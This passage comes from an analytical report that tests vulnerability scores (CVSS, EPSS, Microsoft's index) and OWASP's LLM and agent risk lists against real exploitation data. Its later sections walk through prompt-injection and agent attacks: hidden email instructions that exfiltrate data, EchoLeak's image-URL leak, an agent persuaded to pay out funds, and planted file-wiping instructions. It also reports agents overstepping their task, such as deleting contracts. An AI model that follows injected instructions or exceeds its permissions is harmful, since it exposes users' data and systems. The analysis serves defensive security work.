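Part of the difference is that they compared 130 weaknesses, including very rare ones, while the correlations above cover only common ones. MITRE's *2024 "On the Cusp"* (2024) gives exploitation counts for the 15 weaknesses that just missed that year's list, and 13 of them had no exploited cases. Adding all 15 raises the correlation for 2024 from 0.27 across 25 weaknesses to 0.49 across 40, and a longer list might raise it further. Counting reports is therefore a fair way to separate the most exploited weaknesses from the rest, even though it orders the common ones badly.

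The rest of the difference comes largely from their formula, which combines the probabilities for individual vulnerabilities so that each extra vulnerability can only raise the result. They took those probabilities from EPSS, an automated forecasting system.

If attackers had no preference between weaknesses, and every vulnerability were equally likely to be exploited, ranking weaknesses by combined probability would give the same order as ranking them by number of records, and the correlation would be 1. A correlation of 0.90 is therefore no evidence that attackers favour the weaknesses that researchers report most. Any effect of attackers' preferences on this figure would be in the gap between 0.90 and 1.

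The estimate is reasonable, because a weakness with more vulnerabilities does give attackers more opportunities. But it measures something different from MITRE's counts. Mell and colleagues also found that the estimates rose almost vertically up to about 300 vulnerabilities and were nearly flat from there to more than 23,000, so they barely distinguish between weaknesses above a few hundred. They concluded that the number of vulnerabilities can't replace their measure, despite the high correlation between the two.

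The two approaches gave very different results for request forgery. The estimated chance that at least one such vulnerability would be exploited stayed at 90% or more throughout the study, from April 2021 to March 2024, while MITRE found no exploited case in any of its three sets. Many very small probabilities can produce such an estimate. For example, if 5,000 vulnerabilities each have a 0.05% chance of being exploited, the chance that at least one is exploited is 92%. The two results don't strictly contradict each other, because the estimate also includes old vulnerabilities, which MITRE's sets exclude, and CISA may have missed some attacks.

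They had expected attackers to be exploiting every weakness all the time, given how many vulnerabilities there are, but only 10 weaknesses had an estimated exploitation probability of 1.00 in every week of the study. These included out-of-bounds writes and exposure of sensitive information. For the two years to June 2025, MITRE counted 30 exploited vulnerabilities for out-of-bounds writes and one for exposure of sensitive information.

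## Scores that predict exploitation of single vulnerabilities

The OWASP and MITRE lists rank types of flaw, but security teams also use scores for individual vulnerabilities to decide what to patch first. Some of these scores forecast whether attackers will exploit a vulnerability within 30 days, so anyone with good attack data can check them a month later.

### CVSS as a priority list

CVSS rates severity, not likelihood, but many organisations patch in order of CVSS score, and US federal guidance has encouraged this. Allodi and Massacci (2014), in *Comparing vulnerability severity and exploits using case-control studies*, tested the practice with a case-control study, the method that linked smoking to lung cancer. They took vulnerabilities that the security company Symantec had seen exploited, drew random samples of vulnerabilities with similar characteristics, and checked whether CVSS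 scores distinguished the exploited ones. They concluded that fixing a vulnerability because of its high score was no better than picking one at random. Demonstration exploit code was a better guide, and an exploit on sale in criminal markets was the best.

The raw counts are kinder to CVSS. These come from the preprint, Allodi and Massacci (2013), in *My Software has a Vulnerability, should I Worry?*

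| CVSS score | Vulnerabilities | Exploited | Share exploited |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9 or more | 7,026 | 612 | 8.7% |
| 6 to 8.9 | 20,858 | 393 | 1.9% |
| Below 6 | 21,715 | 272 | 1.3% |

Vulnerabilities in the top band were about seven times as likely to have been exploited as those in the bottom band. Some of that gap may come from Symantec's detection, since its products may miss attacks on old or rare software. Matching similar vulnerabilities is meant to remove such effects, but Allodi and Massacci matched partly on components of CVSS itself, which probably hides some of the score's predictive value.

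In more recent data, without matching, CVSS also does modestly better than chance. Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4* reports that 50.7% of all vulnerabilities are rated 7 or higher by CVSS, and that fixing them would cover 74.6% of the vulnerabilities attacked in the following 30 days. Fixing a random half would cover about half. But only 6% of the fixes to vulnerabilities rated 7 or higher would go to ones attacked in those 30 days.

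CVSS is also too coarse to order the most severe flaws. In *Ties at the Top*, Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026) reconstructed the scores of 38,368 vulnerabilities as they stood 30 days after publication, between March and December 2025. The top 5% by CVSS included 5 of the 40 vulnerabilities that CISA added to the KEV catalogue in the next 180 days, while a random 5% would have included 2 on average. But 1,678 of the 1,919 places in the top 5% went to vulnerabilities tied at 9.8, which Martinuz and Ceravolo ordered by publication time. Breaking the tie in other ways could have given anywhere from 3 to 9.

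### Microsoft's expert forecasts

Microsoft has published exploitability forecasts for flaws in its own products since October 2008. Its engineers analyse each flaw fixed in a monthly update and judge how hard it would be to write a reliable exploit. Partner companies help check the ratings. In the original Exploitability Index, a rating of 1 meant consistently working exploit code was likely within 30 days, and a 3 meant it was unlikely.

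*One Month Analysis* (Reavey, 2008) reviewed the first set of ratings for Microsoft. Exploit code had appeared within two weeks for four flaws rated 1, and none had appeared for the four with the lowest rating. Several other flaws rated 1 also had no public exploit. This did not trouble Reavey, because Microsoft mainly wanted to avoid rating a flaw too low.

The first half of 2009 gives a larger sample. According to ITBusiness.ca (2009), Microsoft reported that 11 of the 41 flaws rated 1 (27%) were exploited within 30 days, and none of the 46 with lower ratings were. Andrew Storms of the security company nCircle called this hit rate "not as good as a coin toss".

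Only 11 of the 87 flaws (13%) were exploited, so a coin toss is the wrong comparison. A customer who fixed the top-rated flaws first would have fixed all 11 while postponing more than half of the work. If Microsoft had assigned the ratings at random, the chance of all 11 landing in the top group would have been about 1 in 9,000.

Storms had a better point about how many flaws received the top rating of 1. Microsoft gave it to nearly half of them, which gave customers little help in setting priorities. An organisation that worries only about rating flaws too low can avoid that error by giving every flaw the top rating. Microsoft also argued that the 30 flaws without a published exploit didn't count against it because the index assesses what is possible, but then it's hard to see what evidence could ever show that a rating of 1 was wrong.

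The index now has four ratings (exploitation detected, more likely, less likely and unlikely) and takes account of trends in attacks. But the event it predicts has become less clear. Microsoft describes the index as the likelihood that a vulnerability will be exploited, while its page on severity ratings describes it as the likelihood of working exploit code within 30 days.

In 2011, Microsoft's *Exploitability Index Improvements Now Offer Additional Guidance* introduced a separate rating for the newest version of each product. In eight months of internal trials, 97 of 256 flaws had been less serious on the newest version or hadn't affected it. Microsoft now publishes only one rating, based on the worst case across all versions, which can overstate the risk for customers who keep their software up to date.

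SonicWall's *Patch Tuesday*, an outside review of 2023, covers too few exploited flaws to support a firm conclusion. It counted 107 flaws that Microsoft rated "more likely" to be exploited and 778 rated "less likely". CISA later added four flaws from that year's updates to the KEV catalogue, and Microsoft had rated two of them "less likely". If the other two were rated "more likely", which SonicWall doesn't specify, the rates were 1.9% and 0.3%. The rating would still have been informative, but one more or one fewer case in either group would change that group's rate by half.

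### How EPSS works

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) relies on statistics instead of engineers' judgement. FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, publishes the scores daily. Each score is the estimated probability that attackers somewhere will exploit a given vulnerability in the next 30 days.

*Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2019) described the original version, which covered the first 12 months after disclosure. It used only 16 variables so that people could calculate a score in a spreadsheet. Knowing the vendor helped predict exploitation. Cyentia's *Exploit Prediction Scoring System* reported that attackers had exploited 21.2% of Microsoft's vulnerabilities but only 0.8% of Apple's and Google's.

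Later versions use machine learning. Version 3 had about 1,500 variables, including the vendor, the vulnerability's age, words in its description, the components of its CVSS score, mentions online and published exploit code. The model learns which combinations of these were associated with past attacks, then applies those patterns to current values. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (2023) describes training version 3 on 6.4 million observed exploitation attempts.

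The developers check a strategy by comparing the vulnerabilities it selects with those attacked in the following 30 days. Effort is the share of all vulnerabilities it selects, coverage is the share of attacked vulnerabilities it selects, and efficiency is the share of its selections that were attacked. The table gives Empirical Security's figures for version 4, released in March 2025, and adds random selection for comparison.

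| Strategy | Effort | Coverage | Efficiency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CVSS 7 or higher | 50.7% | 74.6% | 6% |
| EPSS version 4, set to similar coverage | 6% | About 75% | 47% |
| Random choice | 6% | 6% | About 4% |

By this measure, EPSS achieves about the same coverage as CVSS for an eighth of the work.

Version 5 replaced version 4 on 15 June 2026. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports that version 5 scored 0.633 and version 4 scored 0.514 on the same data. Guessing would score about 0.025, and a perfect model would score 1. The score appears to be efficiency averaged over every level of coverage. The announcement doesn't give coverage or efficiency at any threshold, so the table can't be updated for version 5.

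Empirical Security builds EPSS and sells support for it, and outsiders can't easily repeat its tests. In a document from the vulnerability coordination centre CERT/CC, a member of the EPSS working group calls the process opaque and warns that its data donors could stop contributing at any time. The attack data also have gaps. *GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization* (2026) points out that they depend on honeypots and on whether anyone has written a detection rule for the vulnerability. An attack that sensors can't recognise won't count as a miss when the developers check the forecast.

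### Choosing a threshold

A team that uses EPSS has to decide how high a score must be to justify a fix. Tenable's *EPSS Shows Strong Performance in Predicting Exploits* gives figures for two thresholds from a July 2024 study, which predates EPSS version 4. Fixing everything that scored 0.6 or more gave about 60% coverage and 80% efficiency. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 raised coverage to 80% but reduced efficiency to 50%.

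Suppose a company has 10,000 vulnerabilities, and attackers somewhere will exploit 400 of them in the next month. If the published rates hold for this company, it has these options.

| Threshold | Fixes needed | Attacked vulnerabilities fixed | Attacked vulnerabilities missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EPSS 0.6 | 300 | 240 | 160 |
| EPSS 0.1 | 640 | 320 | 80 |
| CVSS 7 | 5,070 | 298 | 102 |

Moving from 0.6 to 0.1 takes 340 more fixes and covers 80 more attacked vulnerabilities, so about one extra fix in four is useful. Whether that is worthwhile depends on costs. A fix pays for itself when

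EPSS score × chance that this company is hit × loss if it is hit > cost of the fix.

The middle term is needed because EPSS predicts attacks anywhere in the world, not attacks on a particular company. If a break-in would cost a company $500,000, and the company has a 1% chance of being hit when a vulnerability is under attack, a $500 fix is worth making at EPSS scores above 0.1. A $3,000 fix, perhaps more expensive because it means taking a server offline, is worth making only above 0.6.

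This calculation treats the score as a real probability. If vulnerabilities that score 0.1 are attacked 30% of the time, the company will postpone fixes it should have made. Thresholds also need checking after each new version. Empirical Security's *EPSS* notes that the amount of work at a given threshold changed in version 4.

### The dispute over low scores

Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues (2025), in *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals*, concluded that EPSS performs poorly as a forecast. They checked the EPSS scores of 1,226 vulnerabilities from the KEV catalogue at the start of every month from May 2021 to December 2024. Only 244 (19.9%) had ever scored 0.5 or more before CISA listed them, and 275 (22.4%) had no score before then. *FORGE* (2026) cites two more studies that found low or missing scores at the time of listing.

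The monthly snapshots probably explain some of the missing scores. A vulnerability published on the 5th of a month and listed on the 20th would have no score in these data, even if EPSS had scored it every day in between. Attackers also used some vulnerabilities before anyone had published them, and EPSS can't score those in time to warn defenders. That limits what EPSS can do, but it isn't evidence that its probabilities are wrong.

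A good forecast of a rare event is usually low, so low scores alone don't show that EPSS forecasts badly. Suppose that EPSS gives 2,000 new vulnerabilities a score of 0.1 and another 98,000 a score of 0.001, and that attackers then exploit 200 of the first group and 98 of the second. The forecast is perfectly calibrated, because the share of each group that was exploited equals its score. None of the 298 exploited vulnerabilities scored above 0.1, but a team that fixed only the 2,000 in the first group would have covered 67% of them.

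Real KEV listings are rarer than the attacks in this example. Of the vulnerabilities from 2025 that Martinuz and Ceravolo studied, about 0.1% entered the catalogue in the 180-day window. Only very strong evidence would raise the probability of listing for any one of them above 50%.

Koscinski and colleagues looked only at exploited vulnerabilities for this test, so they couldn't tell whether the scores were too low. That requires knowing how many unexploited vulnerabilities had the same scores. The omission also flatters CVSS in their other comparison, which used 600 Microsoft vulnerabilities, 13 of them in the KEV catalogue. CVSS rated 12 of the 13 at 7 or higher, while EPSS scored nine of them below 0.1 and left three unscored. But CVSS gave 7 or higher to more than half of the 600. (The study also tested an "Exploitability Index", which is an academic machine learning score and not Microsoft's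 index.)

To be useful, EPSS has to give higher scores to the vulnerabilities that attackers go on to use, as well as being calibrated. In the example above, giving all 100,000 vulnerabilities a score of 0.003 would also be almost perfectly calibrated, but it wouldn't help anyone decide what to fix.

Two tests would settle most of the dispute. The first would group vulnerabilities with no known exploitation by score and measure what share of each group attackers exploited in the next 30 days. If the share was about 5% for vulnerabilities that scored 0.05, the low scores would be accurate, but if it was 20%, Koscinski and colleagues would have a strong case. The second would compare EPSS with CVSS and with random selection for the same patching effort. Both tests should use attack records that the EPSS developers don't train on. Empirical Security says that version 5 is better calibrated,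 but its announcement includes no data on this.

Martinuz and Ceravolo ran a version of the equal-effort test on EPSS version 4, using KEV listings.

| Published | Later KEV listings | Caught by EPSS | Caught by CVSS | CVSS range, depending on ties | Expected by chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March to December 2025 | 40 | 16 | 5 | 3 to 9 | 2 |
| January to March 2026 | 11 | 3 | 4 | 1 to 5 | 0.6 |

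EPSS clearly did better in the larger group, but the results in the smaller group don't show which score was better. A team that used both shortlists would still have missed more than half of the later KEV listings in each group.

EPSS's 40% coverage here is well below the 75% that its developers report at similar effort. Some of the gap may arise because the 40% is for KEV listings within 180 days, while the 75% is for any attack within 30 days. But the developers' test also includes old vulnerabilities. They see attacks on about 12,000 vulnerabilities a month, while VulnCheck counted an average of about 74 newly exploited ones a month in 2025. The two organisations count differently, but most of the 12,000 must have been under attack already. So the 75% mostly measures how well EPSS identifies continuing attacks, which is easier than predicting new ones.

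### Past exploitation as evidence

Verizon's 2026 breach report found that recent exploitation predicts further exploitation. It also found many KEV entries under attack almost every day, which fits this pattern. A team can act on this without a model by first fixing the vulnerabilities that attackers have used in the past few weeks, but the public record of exploitation is incomplete.

In 2025, Mell and Spring proposed a metric called LEV to fill some of the gaps. Mell works at NIST, the US standards agency that runs the National Vulnerability Database, and Spring works at CISA. LEV estimates the chance that attackers have already exploited a vulnerability. It uses the formula that Mell and colleagues applied to weaknesses, 1 − ∏(1 − *p*), to combine the vulnerability's past EPSS scores, taken 30 days apart. A vulnerability that scored 0.05 in 12 successive periods gets a LEV of 1 − 0.95¹²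 = 0.46.

The formula assumes that the chance of attack in each period is independent of earlier periods, and Verizon's finding gives reason to doubt that. If 100 vulnerabilities all scored 0.05 every month and attackers used only the same five each time, the monthly forecasts would be perfectly calibrated. After a year, LEV would estimate that 46% of the vulnerabilities had been exploited, when only 5% had. This case is extreme, since the scores of those five would probably rise once people noticed the attacks, but it shows that LEV can be far too high even when the EPSS scores behind it are well calibrated. Mell and Spring didn't have the data to measure the error, and NIST asked for industry partners who did.

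### What the ranked lists lack

EPSS is the closest of these scores to a proper forecast. It estimates the probability of a defined event within a set period, and its developers check those estimates against later attacks.

| | Event | Time limit | Probability | Checks against outcomes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EPSS | Exploitation anywhere | 30 days | Yes | Routine, by its developers, and some by outsiders |
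| Microsoft's index | Working exploit code or exploitation | 30 days | No, four ratings | Microsoft's reviews of 2008 and 2009, and some by outsiders |
| CVSS | None | None | No | By outsiders |
| CWE Top 25 | None | None | No | MITRE counts exploited vulnerabilities but doesn't score the list |
| OWASP Top 10 | None | None | No | By outsiders |

If attackers exploited half of the vulnerabilities that EPSS scored at 0.1, everyone would agree that EPSS had been wrong. People don't agree on what would show that OWASP was wrong to rank supply chain failures third in 2025. A tester would have to choose which attacks count and over what period, and OWASP could reasonably reply that it meant something else. MITRE could avoid this problem fairly easily by publishing a forecast of how many vulnerabilities will be exploited for each weakness, then comparing it with its own count a year later.

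EPSS is easier to check than the OWASP list, partly because its purpose is narrower. It can't score a vulnerability until there is a CVE record, and by then the faulty code is already in use, so it can't help a programmer decide which mistakes to guard against in new software. The OWASP list is written for such programmers, but its advice may take years to have an effect, which makes it much harder to test than EPSS's 30-day forecasts.

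## OWASP's lists for language models and AI agents, compared with attacks and failures

OWASP also publishes two ranked lists for AI software. The Top 10 for LLM Applications dates from August 2023 and covers programs built on large language models (LLMs), such as the ones behind ChatGPT. The Top 10 for Agentic Applications dates from December 2025 and covers AI agents, which use a model to choose steps and carry them out with tools such as email or a command line. There are far fewer known attacks to compare these lists with than for web software, and people who collect AI incidents often count researchers' demonstrations as incidents.

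### Three editions of the LLM list

Steve Wilson, who works for the security company Exabeam, founded the LLM list. OWASP's introduction to the 2023 edition describes a group of nearly 500 experts, more than 125 of them active. The group wrote up 43 threats and narrowed them to ten in several rounds of voting. It had almost no incidents to use as evidence. Wilson recalls that the risks were purely theoretical at the time, according to the software security company ReversingLabs.

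The 2025 edition came out in November 2024 and also relied on a vote. When OWASP (2024) announced it, Wilson credited a larger and more diverse group of contributors. OWASP (2026) released the 2026 edition on 3 August. Hundreds of experts worked on it, and it was the first to combine the vote with incident data. Respan (2026), a company that sells tests for AI agents, traces the items through all three editions.

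| Item (2026 name) | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt injection | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Excessive agency | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Supply chain | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Data and model poisoning | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Unbounded consumption (running up costs or overloading the service) | 4 | 10 | 6 |
| Misinformation | 9 | 9 | 7 |
| Hidden context exposure (leaks of instructions the user isn't meant to see) | – | 7 | 8 |
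| Vector and embedding weaknesses (flaws in how a model's documents are searched) | – | 8 | 9 |
| Improper output handling (using a model's output without checking it) | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| Insecure plugin design | 7 | Split up | – |
| Model theft | 10 | Merged | – |

The order has changed a lot for such a young list. The Spearman correlation between the 2023 and 2025 rankings is only 0.43 across the eight items they share, and between the 2025 and 2026 rankings it is 0.65 across all ten items. Some of the movement probably reflects real changes in how companies use models. Jeremy London of Keeper Security told ReversingLabs that most early applications were simple chat interfaces, but agents had become the norm by 2026.

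Other moves are harder to interpret. Improper output handling fell from second to fifth to tenth, even though OWASP widened it to include insecure code written by AI assistants. Advait Patel, who created another OWASP project, says it dropped because everything above it became more urgent. That could explain any fall in any ranking, so it doesn't help us decide whether the 2023 or 2026 voters ranked the risk more accurately.

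### Prompt injection and excessive agency

Suppose a company gives its staff an assistant that summarises their email. A stranger sends an employee a message that ends with an instruction, in white text on a white background, to reply with the whole thread and its attachments. This attack is called prompt injection. The model may follow the stranger's instruction because it receives the employee's request and the stranger's message as one stream of text.

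Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, because in both cases a program mixes data with commands. But Jason Soroko of the security company Sectigo told ReversingLabs that models have no equivalent of the parameterised query, so each defence lowers the chance that an attack succeeds without bringing it to zero. Wilson says that in 2023 the group thought developers could mostly avoid prompt injection if they took enough care, and that this proved false.

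The stranger's instruction does no harm if the assistant can't send email. The assistant only needs to read the mailbox, but its developers may have connected it through an extension that can also send and delete messages. OWASP calls this excessive agency, a category that covers giving a model more functions or permissions than its task needs and letting it take serious actions without anyone's approval. It can cause harm even without an attacker. For example, an employee might ask the assistant to tidy up the inbox, and it might delete a year of contracts.

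### The incident data behind the 2026 ranking

For the 2026 edition, OWASP gathered 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms. It built classifiers to sort the records into categories, and 6,639 had enough detail to sort. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) reports that a vote by practitioners made up three quarters of the ranking and the incident records one quarter. According to ReversingLabs, the project's leaders didn't want one noisy year of data to override the judgement of hundreds of practitioners.

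The vote and the incident data differed most on two items. Prompt injection came first in the vote but would have missed the top ten on incidents alone. Misinformation ranked near the bottom in the vote and near the top by incidents. The vote and the data agreed on sensitive information disclosure, and both supported moving excessive agency up.

A weighted average of ranks wouldn't have kept prompt injection first. It ranked first in the vote and eleventh or lower in the data, so its average would be at least 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5. If disclosure was second in both, as Invicti's account suggests, its average would be 2. OWASP must have combined scores instead, or made some further adjustment. With scores, a large enough lead in the vote could make up for a low score in the data. For example, an item with 100 points in the vote and 5 in the data would get 76, while an item with 60 and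 90 would get 68.

OWASP attributes prompt injection's low incident count to a "defense effect". Quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, OWASP argues that teams defend heavily against prompt injection, so fewer successful attacks reach public databases and the count understates the risk.

This explanation is plausible, but there are reasons to doubt that it accounts for most of the gap. Web developers have worked hard to prevent SQL injection for two decades, and it still appears in the KEV catalogue every year. Wilson also says that attackers' techniques are improving faster than models' ability to detect them. If so, defences can be having a strong effect only if the controls around the models are stopping most of the damage.

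The way incidents are recorded could produce the same gap. Nobody assigns a CVE number when someone tricks a bank's own chatbot, just as nobody assigns one to a flaw in the bank's own website. A classifier might also file a successful injection under its result, such as disclosure of private data. And the defence effect, as OWASP states it, is hard to disprove, because either a high or a low count would support ranking prompt injection first. A better test would compare companies with and without strong defences against prompt injection. If OWASP is right, those without them should suffer many more successful attacks.

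Misinformation's high count has a similar problem. A database of AI harms contains many cases of models getting things wrong, and a vulnerability database contains hardly any, so the item's rank by incidents depends partly on how many records OWASP took from each. This weakens OWASP's interpretation of the high count as a sign that practitioners underestimate what happens when a model's wrong answer feeds into another program.

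Most vulnerability records also show only that someone reported a flaw. When OWASP (2026) promoted the new edition, Wilson described a test against "thousands of real-world incidents", but attackers use only a few per cent of the vulnerabilities reported in ordinary software. Unless OWASP removed the records without evidence of an attack, the data that make up a quarter of its ranking's weight partly reflect what researchers report. MITRE's list was ordered by the same measure, and the order was poor as a result.

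A public dataset shows how loosely people use the word "incident". *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents*, published by a developer under the name emmanuelgjr, lists 7,725 "real-world and research incidents". According to its documentation, an entry can be a real attack, a disclosed vulnerability, a demonstration by researchers or a finding from a security test. It even has an entry for each probe in a program that scans models for weaknesses. The total is close to OWASP's 7,714, though this may be a coincidence. Each entry has a label showing how thoroughly it was vetted, so a careful user could extract a smaller and better sample.

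### The agent list of December 2025

More than 100 researchers, companies and other contributors worked on the agent list, according to OWASP (2025). A review board that included people from NIST, the European Commission and the Alan Turing Institute then evaluated it. OWASP's announcement describes research and review but no vote, and doesn't explain the order of the items. The tenth item may therefore not be the one the contributors considered least serious.

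*OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), by the project's leaders, gives an example for six of the ten items.

| | Item | What goes wrong | Example at launch | Kind of example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Agent goal hijack | Hidden instructions redirect the agent | EchoLeak | Demonstration |
| 2 | Tool misuse | The agent uses a permitted tool harmfully | Amazon Q | Attack |
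| 3 | Identity and privilege abuse | The agent acts with authority it shouldn't have | – | – |
| 4 | Agentic supply chain | The agent loads a tampered tool or component | GitHub MCP exploit | Demonstration |
| 5 | Unexpected code execution | The agent writes or runs unsafe code | AutoGPT | Demonstration |
| 6 | Memory and context poisoning | Planted information distorts later tasks | Gemini memory attack | Demonstration |
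| 7 | Insecure inter-agent communication | Someone forges or alters messages between agents | – | – |
| 8 | Cascading failures | One error spreads through connected agents | – | – |
| 9 | Human-agent trust exploitation | People approve harmful actions because the agent sounds sure | – | – |
| 10 | Rogue agents | The agent departs from its purpose and acts on its own | Replit | Failure without an attacker |

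(MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a common standard for connecting models to outside tools.)

Sotiropoulos (2026), in *Agentic Security*, illustrates the third item with an invented case. A coding assistant holds a powerful access key to a company's code on GitHub. During a handover, the key leaks to another agent meant only to coordinate tasks. An attacker then asks the coordinating agent to make a private project public, and it can comply because it now has the key.

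Researchers had made all six attacks work, so Sotiropoulos and colleagues were strictly correct to write that the examples "are not theoretical risks". But four of the six were demonstrations, and none was in the KEV catalogue.

Many of the people behind the agent list also sell protection against the risks on it. Keren Katz, one of its leaders, works for Tenable, and Michael Bargury, who sat on the review board, runs technology at the agent security company Zenity. A third company, HUMAN, welcomed the list, saying these were "the threats HUMAN has been preparing the industry for". A similar interest contributed to the rejection of the web list's draft in 2017. The agent list is easier to defend than that draft, because none of its items treats the lack of a product as a flaw and its reviewers included people from public bodies with nothing to sell. Still, the contributors' interests are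 a reason to look for evidence from other sources.

### Flaws that attackers used in AI products

Langflow is an open-source program for building AI applications by connecting boxes on a screen. One of its web addresses accepted Python code and checked whether it was valid, without asking for a login. Python works out some parts of a function, such as its default values, when the function is defined, so the check ran any command that a stranger put in a default value. CISA added this flaw, CVE-2025-3248, to the KEV catalogue in May 2025 as missing authentication.

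The attacks on Ray, which spreads AI computing jobs over many machines, were even simpler. Anyone who can reach Ray's job interface can submit a job containing any command. Its maker, Anyscale, disputed that this was a vulnerability because it expected customers to run Ray inside a protected network, but many left it open to the internet. In March 2024, the security company Oligo reported that attackers had been using exposed Ray servers since September 2023 to steal credentials and mine cryptocurrency.

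Five more cases come from incident trackers. OWASP's *ASI Agentic Exploits & Incidents* covers Amazon Q and Postmark, and an outside contributor has proposed adding Freysa and AIXBT. The LiteLLM case is from PointGuard AI's *AI Security Incident Tracker*.

| Case | What the attacker did | Closest item on the AI lists | Ordinary weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ray servers, from September 2023 | Submitted jobs to open servers | Unexpected code execution, read broadly | Missing authentication |
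| Freysa, November 2024 | Talked an agent into paying out its funds | Prompt injection, goal hijack | None that fits well |
| AIXBT, March 2025 | Broke into an agent's dashboard and queued two instructions | Identity and privilege abuse | Compromised login |
| Langflow, 2025 | Ran code through an address with no login | Unexpected code execution, read broadly | Missing authentication |
| Amazon Q, July 2025 | Planted destructive instructions in a coding extension | Tool misuse, supply chain | Malicious code in a component |
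| Postmark imitation, September 2025 | Published a fake email tool that copied messages to the attacker | Supply chain | Malicious code in a component |
| LiteLLM, October 2026 | Released a backdoored version with stolen keys | Supply chain | Malicious code in a component |

Only Freysa clearly needed an AI-specific category. It was a game in which players paid to try to persuade an AI agent to break its one rule, which was never to send money. On the 482nd attempt, a player convinced the agent that its function for approving transfers was for incoming funds, and won about $47,000. A developer could not have found that flaw by looking under "missing authentication". But the organisers had invited the attacks, so the case is weak evidence about crime.

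Amazon Q is a borderline case. The attacker planted malicious content in the extension's code, which is an ordinary supply chain attack, but the content was English instructions for the assistant to wipe the user's files. According to Amazon, an error in the planted code stopped it from running. An AI category helps explain why English text in a software package could be dangerous, but Amazon could have prevented the attack with better control over who could change its code.

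For the other five, an AI category adds little. OWASP's web list already has items for authentication failures and supply chain failures, and missing authentication is also one of the weaknesses that MITRE's Top 25 ranked too low. A developer who knew only the two AI lists would have been worse prepared for Langflow and Ray than one who knew the web list, because neither AI list has an item about requiring a login to reach the server. Sotiropoulos defines the agent list's item on code execution as covering commands "triggered by crafted prompts or poisoned inputs", and these attackers needed neither. OWASP applies the item more broadly in its tracker, which files a flaw in Flowise, another program for building agents, under unexpected code execution, although that flaw let strangers upload files without logging in.

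The AI lists can still help in these cases by describing what is at stake, such as the passwords and access keys that an AI server often holds, but they are much less useful for preventing the break-in.

Seven cases are too few to estimate proportions reliably. Even in a random sample, one case in seven would be consistent with a true share anywhere from less than 1% to 58%. This sample isn't random, because defenders can find attacks on open servers with honeypots and internet scans, while a successful injection against a company's private assistant may leave no obvious trace. The cases show that attackers often don't need AI-specific techniques, but prompt injection could be much more common than one case in seven.

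### EchoLeak and the attention to demonstrations

The most famous vulnerability in an AI product is probably EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711). Aim Security found it in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a company's email and files, and published it in June 2025. An attacker could send an employee an email containing hidden instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot might retrieve that email along with confidential documents, follow the instructions, and put data from the documents into the address of an image. The employee's browser would then request the image without a click, sending the data to the attacker.

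Microsoft fixed EchoLeak, a flaw in Copilot, on its own servers and said that no customers had been affected. Yet Cycode's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* opens with an account of an email that "pulled corporate data out" of Copilot, alongside incidents that did affect users. EchoLeak is also the first example in the launch post by Sotiropoulos and colleagues, which doesn't mention Langflow or Ray, although attackers had been exploiting both for months or years by then.

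OWASP's tracker has the same gap. A revision from autumn 2025 lists 17 exploits and incidents but omits Langflow and Ray. Twelve appear to be demonstrations or disclosed flaws with no sign of an attack, and two are failures without an attacker. The other three are attacks, but one of them, ToolShell, targeted Microsoft's SharePoint, an ordinary server for sharing documents. In its entry, OWASP says that agents exploited it but gives no details.

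Prompt injection is much more prominent in the demonstrations than in the attacks. OWASP's descriptions mention it in five of the 12 demonstrations. A sixth has it in the title, but its description is about a malicious web page that reached a developer's tool because the tool had no login. This looks much like the gap in ordinary software, where cross-site scripting is the most reported weakness but command injection is the most exploited. Researchers have good reasons to study prompt injection, since it's new and nobody can fully fix it, while attackers may prefer whatever works most reliably.

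Risk lists should include demonstrations, because a list limited to flaws already used in attacks would have negative lead times, as OWASP's early web editions did. EchoLeak may be the best outcome a security researcher can hope for, since a dangerous flaw was found and fixed before anyone is known to have used it. But the amount of attention such demonstrations get doesn't match the needs of the companies that read these lists. Microsoft's customers had nothing to install after EchoLeak. People running Langflow or Ray had to update it or take it off the open internet themselves, so they needed a warning more.

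We also can't use the tracker to judge which items on the agent list matter most, because OWASP often assigns one case to many items. The part of the 2026 version covering February to June 2025 has seven established entries, which OWASP gives 25 labels in total. One vulnerability in OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, counts towards seven of the ten items. Together, the seven entries cover every item on the list at least once, including rogue agents. The labels are also inconsistent. The launch post uses the GitHub exploit to illustrate supply chain flaws, but the tracker lists what seems to be the same exploit under five other items and not under supply chain flaws.

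OWASP's quarterly reports are another source, but they cover few incidents. OWASP (2025) states that its spring 2025 round-up mixes documented exploits with research. The report for the first quarter of 2026 covers eight incidents, according to the news site Claw Times, and OWASP describes the second-quarter report as six "selected cases". In the first half of 2026, VulnCheck's bait machines alone detected attacks on 61 new vulnerabilities.

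### Events after the agent list

Attacks and failures in 2026 came after the agent list was published, so they test it as a forecast. The results should be read with caution because OWASP and its contributors classify most of these incidents.

In one of the first events, from late December 2025 into January, attackers used Claude and ChatGPT to help find and exploit weaknesses in Mexican government agencies' systems. SC Media's *AI-driven attacks target governments, cloud agents, supply chains* reports that the campaign exposed about 150 GB of sensitive data. According to Claw Times, OWASP classified it as tool misuse on the agent list, and as excessive agency and information disclosure on the LLM list. But the AI systems were the attackers' tools, not the agencies' own applications, so the agencies couldn't have protected themselves by giving an assistant fewer permissions. Counting this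 breach as a success for the lists makes their coverage look better than it was.

The backdoored release of LiteLLM, which programs use to connect to models from many companies, can more fairly be counted as a success. It clearly falls under the fourth item, supply chain. OWASP was ten months ahead of this attack, but the imitation of Postmark came three months before the list.

### Agents that failed without an attacker

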